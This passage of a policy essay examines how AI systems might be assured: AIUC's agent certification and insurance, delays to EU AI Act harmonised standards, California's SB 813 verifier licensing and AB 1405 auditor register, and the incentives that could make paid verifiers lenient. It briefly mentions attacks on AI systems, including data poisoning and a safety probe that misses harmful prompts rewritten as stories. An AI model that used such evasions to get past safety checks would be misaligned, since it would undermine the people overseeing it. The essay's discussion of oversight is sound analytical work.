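### Too few claims, or too many at once

An insurer can set an accurate discount only if it knows how much a safeguard reduces losses. Suppose it has 100 customers like the retailer, and half of them use the monitor. It would typically receive about two claims a year from the customers without the monitor and one from those with it. A difference that small could easily be luck. With 2,000 customers, it would expect 40 claims from the first group and 15 from the second, and the benefit would be clear. AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and a claim from two years ago may involve a model that nobody uses any more.

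Kvist accepts this, and expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data. Early losses are normal for a new kind of insurance, and AIUC's tests can partly substitute for claims data. But the tests measure how often an agent fails under attack, not how often it will be attacked or how much each failure will cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that agents are becoming harder to insure, because their abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability.

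The companies that want cover may also be unusually risky. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that businesses that use generative AI heavily or have already had serious incidents tend to be more interested in insuring against its risks. Akerlof described the same problem in health insurance. Testing each agent before selling a policy addresses this problem well, which is probably the strongest argument for AIUC's method.

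Testing agents one by one does much less to limit losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the retailer without the monitor and collects $120 million a year in premiums. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about 40 claims a year, or $80 million, and will very rarely get more than the 60 its premiums can cover. But suppose half the customers use the same model, and a faulty update causes the $2 million mistake at all of them. The insurer then owes $1 billion, more than eight years of premiums. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are already discussing exclusions for cases where one model or platform causes losses at many companies.

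Shared safeguards make this problem worse in one respect. ElevenLabs' customers can get certified cheaply because they rely on the same built-in protections, but a flaw in those protections would affect all of them. An insurer could limit its losses by capping how many companies it covers that use the same model, but it might then run out of customers because there are only a few leading developers.

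### Who checks the certifier?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps companies fix their weaknesses before it tests them. The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and many received inflated grades. TBPN Digest describes AIUC's standard as partly modelled on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

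AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. However, traditional insurers currently hold that risk. A run of bad claims would still hurt AIUC because insurers would stop trusting its certificates, but that could take years, and until then AIUC would earn money from every company it certified.

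Insurers provide a better defence because they lose money if the tests are too easy, whereas the rating agencies did not have to repay investors when highly rated debt turned out to be worthless. An insurer at Lloyd's can demand harder tests or refuse to cover an agent. This only works if a company buys insurance as well as the certificate, because otherwise no insurer loses money when the company's agent fails.

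AIUC also takes advice from more than 250 security leaders at large American companies. Many of these companies buy AI agents, so they have good reason to want a demanding standard. Some advisers are sellers. ElevenLabs helps write the requirements for voice agents, and KPMG joined the group when it received its certificate. Sellers know a lot about how their products fail, but they also benefit from requirements they already meet.

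Schellman says it is an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. But companies choose their own auditors, and Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may look less closely at the evidence. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller can decide what to submit. A bank might see a certificate for an agent that only answers questions, then buy a version that can also move money. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

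Another reply, from the podcast notes, is that auditors can't turn the certificate into a formality because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or it doesn't. This is convincing for leaks and invented answers, which a tester can count. But Zeltser notes that some controls in the areas of safety and society rest on judgement, and that documents alone can satisfy them.

### Which risks a premium can reach

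Insurance is most likely to improve safety where accidents are fairly common, cost the policyholder money, and happen to different companies at different times. Examples include an AI agent promising refunds it shouldn't or sending one customer's records to another. Insurers can learn from such accidents within a few years, and the companies responsible will usually have to pay for them.

The premium leaves out externalities. If nine-tenths of the retailer's $2 million loss fell on strangers who could not sue, the monitor would lower the premium by only $7,500, so the retailer would not spend $40,000 on it. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends compulsory insurance for some uses and strict liability for some AI harms, which would make companies pay even when they had taken reasonable care.

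Very large harms exceed what an ordinary policy covers, even when the victims can sue. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It would save society an average of $5 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $50 million would save an average of only $25,000 a year, and could offer a discount of roughly that size. Neely, who is enthusiastic about AIUC, repeats the idea that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage, which is four times the highest limit AIUC has advertised. The company's own incentive is also limited, because it can't lose more than it owns and, as Levine (2025) joked in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, the most extreme disaster would leave nobody to sue.

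Kvist proposes dividing the risk as the United States did for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first part of the damage from a reactor accident and the government promised to cover a further part. For AI, Kvist also expects catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest unless a specified disaster happens, in which case the investors lose their money. These arrangements would help compensate victims, but they would encourage safeguards only if the investors or the government also checked the AI systems and charged more for dangerous ones. If the government promised to pay without checking the systems or charging for the risk, it would be giving developers free insurance.

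AIUC-1 could still help reduce severe risks that the premium doesn't reflect. A company that wants the certificate to reassure banks must also meet the requirements on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, even though meeting them would save its insurer almost nothing. AIUC could tighten those requirements without waiting for insurance claims. But the companies it certifies mostly build products on other companies' models, and the developers that train those models have to do much of the work of preventing catastrophic misuse.

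## Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI

In the European Union, some technical standards have a legal force that a private standard such as AIUC-1 lacks. The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, hiring and policing. If a system meets a standard that the European Commission has approved for one of those requirements, the authorities presume that it meets the requirement.

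The Act needs standards because its requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, meaning it should keep working properly when something goes wrong, but the Act doesn't specify how to test for that. A standard can specify a test, and an employer buying software to rank job applicants can then ask every supplier for results from that test.

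### How a standard gains legal force

Two private organisations are writing the standards: the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists what the standards must cover.
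2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft.
3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry, and vote on it.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

A standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. Its legal benefit, the presumption of conformity, begins only after the fifth stage, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then persuade the authorities that its own tests are good enough.

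Harmonised standards are more likely to create customers for tools that test, log and monitor AI than for outside auditors, because makers of hiring software and most other systems on the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses can check their own compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that among those uses only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors.

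The standards also have little effect on the most advanced general-purpose models, whose developers have separate obligations. Those developers can follow a code of practice, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later.

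JTC 21 missed that deadline. Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, told national governments in September 2025 that the first mature drafts would be ready for public comment in the last quarter of the year. Its presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision. Danish Standards blamed the delays on the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The committee had also started work more than a year before the final text of the Act came out.

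In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry went well.

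EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. It sets out how a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market) should organise the design, testing, documentation and monitoring of its systems. The enquiry on the draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it has legal effect from 14 October.

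The table gives the latest recorded stage for each of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Most entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area | Standard or draft | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft issued in May 2026 |
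| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | In development in July 2026 |
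| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

### The law waits for the standards

The main high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The obligations for the listed uses, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

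The European Union said it delayed the obligations mainly because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Applying the obligations on time would have raised companies' costs, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same requirement differently. These concerns are reasonable, but they also mean that a private committee's slow progress delayed a public law. The European Union gave a much shorter extension for the duty to mark AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

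The new dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect in May 2027, comfortably in time, but the robustness standard is further behind. A draft that entered enquiry at the start of January 2027 would take effect in mid-December, two weeks after the obligations begin for hiring software.

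The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. Systems already on sale when the obligations begin don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could remain on sale to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off any safety improvement that would count as a significant change.

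Intermediaries lose customers during the delay. A start-up that sells robustness tests and spends €200,000 a month would need another €3.2 million to survive the extra 16 months. After this delay, investors may also put less trust in the next deadline.

### Turning "robust" into a test

The robustness requirement shows how much work it takes to turn a legal requirement into a usable test. Article 15(4) of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. The Commission adds almost nothing to this in the robustness section of its request, where it tells the committee to cover everything in Article 15(4). Elsewhere in the request, it asks for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but the committee has to devise them.

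For software that ranks job applicants, the committee would have to make four decisions. The answers here are invented:

1. **Which faults matter?** The test introduces typing errors, unusual file formats and a different order of sections, none of which should affect an applicant's chances.
2. **What should the tester measure?** The tester counts how often one of these changes turns an interview into a rejection, or the reverse.
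3. **How many changed results are acceptable?** The limit is 2%.
4. **How much evidence is enough?** The tester must be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. In a test of 1,000 altered applications, no more than 12 results may change.

The software's maker could run this test, fix the system if it failed, and keep the results for the authorities. An applied builder could sell the test to every company in the industry.

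Statistics can answer the fourth question. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first question is harder. For image classifiers, researchers often use this definition of robustness:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is an altered version, f is the classifier's answer, and ε is the largest change the test allows. The classifier is robust if no change of size ε or smaller alters its answer. But there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a job application. A sentence can keep its meaning through a complete rewrite, yet a tiny edit such as deleting the word "not" can reverse it. Even for images, small changes to the pixels don't represent the effects of fog or a dirty lens well.

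Whether a system passes can depend on which faults the standard tests for. If a standard tested only long prompts, Google's probe would look excellent despite its weakness against attacks rewritten as stories. Setting the acceptable limit is also difficult, because researchers can measure how many applicants the software rejects by mistake, but not how many such mistakes society should tolerate.

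The European Commission leaves much of the choice of accuracy measures to providers. It has requested standards under which they "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy, with common measures for particular kinds of system "where justified". A provider could therefore favour the measure on which its system does best. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to choose their own measures to prevent this.

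The cybersecurity draft is more specific. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers attacks such as data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. Its list of attacks closely follows the Act's wording, so the draft's main contribution will be the promised "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions.

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers companies to that draft, but the number is now used for the draft on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the listing for prEN 18229-2 from the German standards body DIN, has the old title but describes the new contents. DIN lists robustness as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, two days after the requirement was originally due to apply. The committee can presumably reuse some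 earlier work, but it has needed more specialists. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an appeal for experts to join the drafting.

### A certificate for the company's procedures

Companies that don't want to wait can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation manages AI. It requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. A certifier checks that the company does these things. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the certifiers.

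Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic did so in January 2025. Microsoft has included the standard in its checks on some suppliers of AI services. Large sellers evidently find the certificate useful, and at least one large buyer considers it. But these examples don't show how many firms hold one, or how often buyers reject a supplier without one.

The certificate is weak evidence of how a given model behaves. Suppose two companies test their chatbots before release and require a manager to approve the results. One manager accepts a harmful answer in every 1,000 conversations, and the other accepts one in every 20. Both companies could have well-documented procedures and earn the certificate, even though one chatbot gives harmful answers 50 times as often. Either company could also replace its model and keep the certificate if it followed its procedures.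 Good procedures do make it more likely that somebody will notice a fault and be responsible for fixing it.

The Commission's request for standards under the AI Act allows harmonised standards to use international ones only if they fit the Act's purpose, which includes protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and EN 18286 ties a company's procedures to the Act's requirements. The draft of EN 18286 included an annex comparing the two standards, which should help companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 reuse their work.

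EN 18286 is a standard for procedures, so a provider that follows it gains a presumption that its quality management complies with the Act, but not that its product is accurate or robust. The omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management obligation in a simplified way, which may reduce demand for the full standard.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's top court ruled in 2016, so the public should know who writes them.

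Outsiders can't easily check the charge of dominance because they can't see who sits on the committee. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and wrote that important issues remained, particularly about transparency.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, said in a presentation to standards officials that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate (ETUC, 2026). ETUC can give a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth". The national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have 34 experts to send to them. A large technology company with offices across Europe can more easily put an employee on many of the national committees.

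CEN-CENELEC replies that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small businesses, academics and civil society groups. The committee's May 2025 meeting brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Its task group on inclusiveness runs workshops and surveys. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

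The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, "market driven" activity and that the Commission has no power to write the technical content of standards. But seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can also refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

These replies show that the committee is open to many groups, but not that those groups have much influence. ETUC, which complained about the cost of taking part, knows the committee well because its representative became a co-chair of the inclusiveness task group. The emergency measures probably make the imbalance worse, because a small group of already active experts is likely to favour organisations that could afford to be active. Comments may also come too late. If a union points out during the enquiry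 that a test for hiring software ignores applicants with disabilities, but the national bodies approve the draft and JTC 21 skips the final vote, the correction has to wait for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication after a successful enquiry the normal route for European standards, with changes starting in late 2026.

Companies need to be involved because they know how their systems fail and which tests they can run. Safety researchers have less reason to join, because drafting a standard takes years and earns them far less prestige than a paper would. Funders could change this fairly cheaply by paying for their time. Ten researchers who each gave a day a week for two years would contribute about 900 days, which would cost €630,000 at €700 a day.

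## California's SB 813 and state-approved verifiers

Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California will approve private organisations that assess AI systems using their own methods, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Europe's AI Act, by contrast, depends on standards that committees take years to write. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do will get much less protection from lawsuits than the bill first offered.

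### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a system they call "regulatory markets". The government decides what result it wants, such as AI models that don't help amateurs make biological weapons. It licenses several private regulators, and every developer must pay one of them for oversight. The regulators choose their own tests and compete for customers. The government checks whether they achieve the result and can revoke the licence of any that doesn't.

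Ball, a policy researcher who later worked at the White House, proposed a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's plan, called private governance (Ball 2025). Private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have harmed) when customers misused their models. Ball's plan relies on this protection to create demand, which Hadfield and Clark's plan creates by law.

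Supporters of both plans think that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that detailed rules go out of date too quickly. An IVO could add a new kind of attack to its tests without waiting for a committee to vote.

Fathom, a non-profit that employed Ball as a fellow, turned private governance into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. It says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a February 2026 workshop where panellists said that industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest in a market that had not shown it could grow. Fathom suggests that developers might join for a competitive advantage, legal protection or insurance cover.

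### How the legal shield shrank

SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' records. In 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows how much the plan changed after that.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
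| Early 2025 | The state attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Later in 2025 | The state attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new AI safety commission | No special protection |
| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence |

Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice, and he sues its developer. Under the early 2025 version, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified when the man was injured, with an exception, noted by the law firm Pillsbury, for intentional misconduct. Under the later 2025 version, the court would have had to presume that the developer had been careful, but the man could have tried to prove otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case,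 so the court can weigh it with the other evidence.

The difference could be worth millions of dollars a year. For a developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, a defence that blocked four-fifths of the claims would save $16 million. An audit that only made courts a little more sympathetic, reducing damages by 5%, would save $1 million, roughly the price of one company-wide audit.

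An audit could also hurt the developer. The signed text refers only to whether an audit took place, not to whether the result was favourable. If the auditors had warned that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and the developer had done nothing, the man's lawyers would want the court to know. A developer that suspects its product has serious faults may therefore prefer not to have an audit, which SB 813 allows.

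### What the signed law requires of an IVO

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. The Government Operations Agency, which manages much of the state's administration, has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs and the application procedure. The law sets no deadline for approving the first IVO.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions without being controlled by the company it assesses. That company can pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs over failings such as misleading reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

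The law sets no required level of safety for AI systems. The version before the Assembly in June 2026 would have created two levels of safety standard: a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced level for developers that went well beyond that minimum. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced level, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough to oversee standards for every industry. The final text omits the commission and both levels. The agency will convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify suitable standards.

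California has therefore adopted the licensing part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, but not the part in which the government decides what result is required. Two IVOs could assess the same model by different standards and both comply with the law.

Buyers won't learn much about how strict each IVO is. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but not on how many systems it assessed or what it found. A hospital comparing two IVOs therefore couldn't estimate how often each one approves a bad system.

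A developer can still use an IVO's report in its marketing, and a bank may trust an assessor with state approval more than one without it. But the state must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Where feasible, the agency should also accept audits that companies prepared for similar purposes, which could save a developer from paying for the same work twice. These benefits may attract companies that sell to cautious customers, but they give a developer little reason to pay for tests of risks that its customers don't worry about.

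### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, such as a check that a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under the state's 2025 frontier AI law. It would probably not cover METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

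From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without joining a state register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for registered auditors:

- They can't check a system that they helped design or operate.
- They can't assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit.
- They can't look for a job with the client while working on the audit.
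- They must tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years.

The rule on disclosing gaps would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. For example, if OpenAI restricted an auditor to one part of one model's training, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client, not to the public.

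The signed law's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients is weaker than the one in the bill's 2025 version, which barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the signed law, an auditor could apply for a job with a developer within days of passing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to be lenient.

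The register may also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version. The signed law allows the agency to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered that estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a non-profit with 15 staff might give up on California audits.

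Neither law requires anyone to buy an audit, but their greatest effect on demand may be to make it easier to pass a law that does. By July 2026 California had considered bills to require independent AI audits but had not enacted any such requirement. The 2025 law on frontier AI once included an annual audit, but lawmakers removed it before passing the bill. Business groups had argued that the auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. The business groups' argument will be harder to make once California has approved IVOs and registered auditors.

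Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut has gone further than California in giving IVOs a legal role. A spring 2026 law lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs for a multiyear pilot. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that an IVO's certificate will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. With at most five IVOs, the department could compare their work closely, but there will probably be too few serious accidents during such a small pilot to show which IVO judged the risks best.

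Virginia has not created IVOs. According to Weil, it has only told a state commission to study them.

Illinois legislators chose compulsory audits instead. In spring 2026 they passed SB 315, which would require developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

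The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire IVOs licensed by the federal government. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, an auditor would check that a developer follows its own safety framework, and an IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough. For example, if a framework required yearly tests of each model for dangerous abilities, the auditor would confirm that the tests took place, and the IVO would judge whether once a year was often enough.

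That separation fixes a weakness in laws that only make developers keep their promises, since a developer can comply by promising very little. It also gives IVOs the harder job, because they must decide how much testing is adequate and there is no agreed answer.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now has two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own system. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In December 2026 all three were still proposals.

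The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This could create customers for auditors immediately, a year before California has to publish its criteria for a good auditor. Until governments settle those criteria, developers have a lot of freedom to pick auditors they like.

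### Why a verifier might be lenient

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks IVOs have a serious design flaw. In most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. A strict verifier may lose the customer to a more lenient one, so competition lowers standards. Critics have compared both this arrangement and AIUC's certificates to the credit ratings that failed in 2008.

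California's ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier also wants the developer's business next year. Suppose an IVO has five clients and makes a profit of $1 million a year from each. If it fails one of them, the client leaves and the IVO loses $1 million a year. If it wrongly passes the client and the state finds out, it loses its licence and the whole $5 million. Being lenient pays unless the state catches at least one wrong pass in five. With n equally profitable clients, leniency pays whenever

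q < 1/n

where q is the chance that the state catches a wrong pass and withdraws the licence. This leaves out the IVO's conscience and its reputation with other customers, both of which could make it stricter. Still, an IVO with a single client would gain from leniency even if the state caught nine wrong passes in ten. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an IVO that specialises in them may depend heavily on each one.

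Weil argues that rewarding certified developers with a liability shield makes the conflict worse, because it encourages them to do whatever earns the certificate instead of finding the best way to reduce risk. California's final law largely avoids this problem because it offers developers so little for passing, but that also gives them less reason to hire an IVO. A legislature that makes the certificate more valuable will increase both the demand for verification and the pressure on verifiers to approve everyone.

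Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. UL built its reputation while answering to those insurers. Manufacturers' payments now do less damage because people who buy toasters usually face the risk of being burned themselves, so they want serious tests. A company that buys an AI agent has less reason to care whether the agent could attack someone else's network.

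### How supporters reply

In its response to the FRONTIER Act, Fathom argues that competition can work if the government holds both developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk. IVOs would then compete to find better ways of meeting it. The workshop's panellists pointed out that typical tests use a handful of prompts, although some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges. An IVO that found a cheap way to test long conversations could win customers without lowering its standards.

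This is a reasonable hope if the government can tell good tests from bad ones. Weil doubts that it can, and argues that a government with that much expertise would hardly need private verifiers. I think Weil overstates the problem.

Checking a sample of an IVO's work takes fewer experts than assessing every model. In the example with five clients, the state would need to catch only one wrong pass in five. Governments can also hire such experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues.

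Another reply is that the alternative to IVOs may be no outside check at all. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball imagines a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. The public would have the figures but couldn't tell whether they were true. California's 2025 law has this weakness because it requires frontier developers to publish safety plans but doesn't require anyone to verify that the developers follow them. A lenient IVO could still catch a developer that ignored its plan altogether, but it could also do harm if customers trusted its approval too much.

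Supporters also expect the law to create demand that builds a verification profession. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier safety is now inside the companies that build the models, and that the FRONTIER Act would draw engineers and security researchers into verification. Independent verification could also allow insurers to cover AI.

### Making insurers the verifiers

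Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers. The government would require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance, set the minimum coverage, and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the developers themselves or hire specialists. Unlike an IVO, an insurer that charged a dangerous developer too low a premium would lose its own money. Insurers could also reassess a developer before it began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights.

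Compulsory insurance would also cover harms that developers can now ignore because they could never pay for them. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage and the developer has $10 billion in assets. The developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $40 billion. If the law required $30 billion of insurance, the developer and insurer would together have $40 billion at stake, and only the remaining $10 billion would fall on people who could not have prevented the accident.

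An insurer may have better reasons to invest in safety than its customers do. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours' houses as well as the owner's. The owner gains only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains most of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers could profit from research that made all their models safer.

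The hardest part would be finding the insurance. OpenAI reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million in 2025, one per cent of the amount in the example. Requiring much more than insurers would sell would amount to a ban on frontier development, while requiring only what they already sell would leave most of a large disaster uncovered. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, by charging more when they were unsure of the risk. Developers that were hard to assess would pay the most, which would give them a reason to be more open. Weil accepts that some developers might have to slow down because they couldn't afford the premium, and regards that as an intended effect of the system.

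Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security, so they could charge for risk but did little to reduce it. AI insurers often can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. They have a financial reason to find out, but they still need access and competent evaluators.

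Weil also concedes that insurance won't price the most extreme risks, such as an AI disaster as costly as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more reason than a paid auditor to prevent such a disaster. Weil therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, with direct public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. All frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act, so each would have a reason to care how its competitors behaved.

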